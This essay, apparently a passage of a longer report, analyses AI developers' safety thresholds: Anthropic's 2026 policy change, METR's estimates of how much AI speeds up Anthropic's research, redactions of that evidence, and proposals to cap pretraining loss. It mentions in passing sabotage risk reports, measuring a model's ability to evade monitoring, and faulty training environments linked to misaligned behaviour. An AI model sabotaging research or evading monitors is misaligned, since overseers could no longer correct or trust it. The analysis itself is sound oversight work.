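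The third row shows that someone can justify a safeguard at any probability above zero by assuming a large enough harm. The same reasoning would apply to every later model and every stricter safeguard. A developer can limit this problem by publishing its estimates of harm and probability, so that outsiders can challenge them, and by applying the same estimates to the next model.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

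When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it said it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", without proof that its models were dangerous. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly failed. Its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. This uncertainty, it wrote, "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

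A 20% chance of danger may be enough for one company to pay for a narrow filter. Restricting every developer has much larger costs, so a government may reasonably want a higher probability before doing so. The government also has to trust an estimate from the company that sells the model. The company doesn't solve this problem by adding safeguards without proof of danger, because outsiders learn that it is worried but get no new evidence that the model is dangerous.

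Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, to get stronger evidence, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A late trial result is still useful if it shows danger. If novices succeed much more often with an old model's help, a newer model that is at least as capable probably helps them too, so a slow trial can show that current models are above a capability threshold. It can seldom show that they are below the threshold, because a newer model may be dangerous even if the old one was harmless. To show that a new model is below the threshold, a developer needs faster tests, or has to start a trial before release with the most capable version it has and accept some delay.

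### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic gave two more reasons for the change. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their attention towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards that the old policy implied for more capable models. For the second reason, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

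The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For new weapons, it plans protections at least that strong across a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

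The obvious criticism is that Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for more caution in 2025 and for weaker promises in 2026. Under the old policy, doubt about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold counted as a crossing, so the "much less clear" verdict on Mythos 5 could have triggered the next level of safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic could judge the model to be below CB-2 and release a filtered version.

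Anthropic's better defence of promising less is that some of the old requirements were infeasible, which would be true even if it had proved the danger. Doubt about the danger explains why the company failed to persuade others, but it doesn't justify weakening its own commitments. Although Anthropic promised less, it launched Fable 5 with much broader biology filters than Opus 4 had. It later relaxed them, but they still cover whole fields of research.

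Critics had complained about weakened promises before the policy changed. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating from an early commitment to define its tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training a model that reached ASL-3. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word by "treating" Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without deciding that it was one. If a policy ties duties to a definite finding, a developer can add the safeguards and still avoid the other duties by not making that finding.

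A developer can close that gap by committing to a duty that applies whether or not it finds that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has done this for automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for that capability, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic's policy required a written case about the risk of sabotage by a model only once the model crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

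## A case: estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model, so it didn't have to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It still had to estimate how much its models were speeding up AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and build safeguards for the next. In 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports on this question and then made its own estimate using evidence from inside the company.

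### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the policy that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that AI's own research work, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

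To apply this, Anthropic has to estimate the current and earlier rates of progress, then judge what caused any difference between them. It may also need to forecast progress, because expected progress counts too.

The choice of earlier period matters a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A company could therefore have doubled its older pace with little help from AI. The condition about cause excludes that case, but it is the hardest part to check.

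### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

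The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

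The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as fifteen who each saw a 0.1% chance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The reviewers also thought the survey might have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic said in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule the capability in or out, and in one table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only summaries. It also doubted that staff could judge such questions well, because people in its own trials had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work.

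Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because evidence that AI cannot fully replace a researcher does not show that a model is below Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. AI could run every experiment and analyse every result while people chose the direction of research, and progress might speed up enormously.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had neither kind of evidence when it released the model in February, so although its conclusion about the risk was right, it had not established this in time for the release decision. METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the risk report nor the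 review covered.

### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR had much better evidence for its next attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI from 12 August to 29 October. The team also held about 15 interviews, but it did not test the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

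Most of the team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The doubts about this estimate fall into the kinds that also affect longer forecasts:

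| Kind of uncertainty | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How accurate is each model's score? | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Structure | How is difficulty spread across the benchmark tasks? | Anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Structure | Should the analysis include other developers' models? | 1.4 times if it does |
| Validity | Do gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended work? | Unknown |
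| Cause | How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, by METR's own guess |

The published interval again covers only the first row. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to some of the lower figures. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

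Another structural question is whether progress sped up permanently or jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the internal models that METR added rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. The distinction affects forecasts because a forecaster can't count on another jump. Extending dprkay's slope gives about 1.6 years of progress at the earlier rate in the next year, compared with 1.9 for METR's.

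### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old rate. Adding only AI's contribution to the old rate would give 1.8 times the old rate. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI's contribution alone to double it.

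The most serious criticism of METR's estimate concerns this attribution. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still running in November 2026, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Nobody credits AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's may likewise have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

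This fits what METR believes about late 2025. The disagreement is over what kept progress fast for the following year. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot settle the question from the published analysis.

Anthropic has published other measures of AI's contribution, but they are less closely related to the quantity in its threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

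A twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a doubling of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra's rough model gives labour and computing power equal weight. It implies that researchers now have to work perhaps ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double the old rate. The agreement with the polls is weak support, because it depends on the weight assumed for labour. Equal weights give labour an exponent of 0.5, so 12 times the labour speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. An exponent of 0.25 would give a factor of only 1.9.

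### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

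METR was right about the wording "not yet", which made an almost even chance sound like a finding. Nobody can measure this quantity well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

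By early November, Anthropic had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

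The benchmark evidence is not enough to show which of these views is right. If the uncertainty around the 1.9 estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with its width set to match the upper end of METR's interval, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 20% higher than the rate METR used, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.7-fold increase by the policy's measure.

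Other parts of the policy's wording make the threshold easier to reach. AI only has to be a plausible cause, so METR's guess of 80% is enough even though AI's share alone would not double the rate. Expected progress also counts, and a company that says it may imminently meet a threshold is close to saying it expects to. The fairest reading is that by October, Anthropic was about as likely to have crossed the threshold as not. Anthropic would have had to act under its older rule, which treated a threshold as crossed if the company could not rule that out.

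### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

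That is a reasonable concern, because publishing a method for faster research could speed up the whole industry. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive as well as useful to other labs. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to any one redaction.

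Readers who can't see the hidden evidence can still infer something about it by comparing METR's conclusions with the published data. The public benchmark analysis gives 1.9 times, with alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9. After seeing all the evidence, METR estimated about 2 and considered 1.3 and 3 unsurprising. The hidden evidence therefore seems to have changed its estimate of the rate very little. No comparable public figure exists for AI's share of the acceleration, so accepting the 80% figure depends much more on trusting METR. Even seeing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

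The terms of access also affect how far readers should trust the result. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's whole review, but it did not do so and redacted nothing. In the autumn, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. But midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

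Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the assessment, and he supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it confidential.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Developers could also publish a simple number regularly. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using it to compare developers. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning begins. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

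loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

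OpenAI's models could pass through that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.02 would take 11 months at the older rate and less than seven weeks at the newer one.

The sevenfold increase does not mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, so the new rate looks high partly because the old one was so low. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, and Ord suspects the sudden bend is an artefact of the measurement.

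If the bend is real, it weakens nostalgebraist's account, in which each company sped up only once. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it could not directly have caused OpenAI's pretraining loss to fall faster in 2026. The data do not show whether AI's help with research caused the faster fall.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own loss curve and a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models, whose scores on Anthropic's capability index appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report:

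| Model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although they differed by 22 points. The trend in METR's graph of Anthropic's models since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, so if the scales match, a limit on loss could miss about nine months of progress at that rate.

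Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing a model's training so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

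Even when companies report their losses honestly, the figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 700, the loss per token is 0.70 when the passage has 1,000 tokens and 0.54 when it has 1,300. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

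Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies, and had proposed using it alongside other measurements. Larsen and colleagues support a limit that uses loss this way, even though they think companies might reach superhuman AI researchers by improving the later training of models they already have. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during the limit and could catch up very quickly once it ended.

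Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on capability scores would have applied to o3, but developers can measure those scores only after training, when staff may already be using the model. They can measure loss earlier and so could stop before reinforcement learning begins. A limit triggered by either loss or capability would therefore be harder to avoid than a limit based on only one of them. A limit on the speed-up of AI research would be much harder to apply. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not rule out a speed-up factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so companies bound by a limit of 2 could have disputed indefinitely whether they had reached it.
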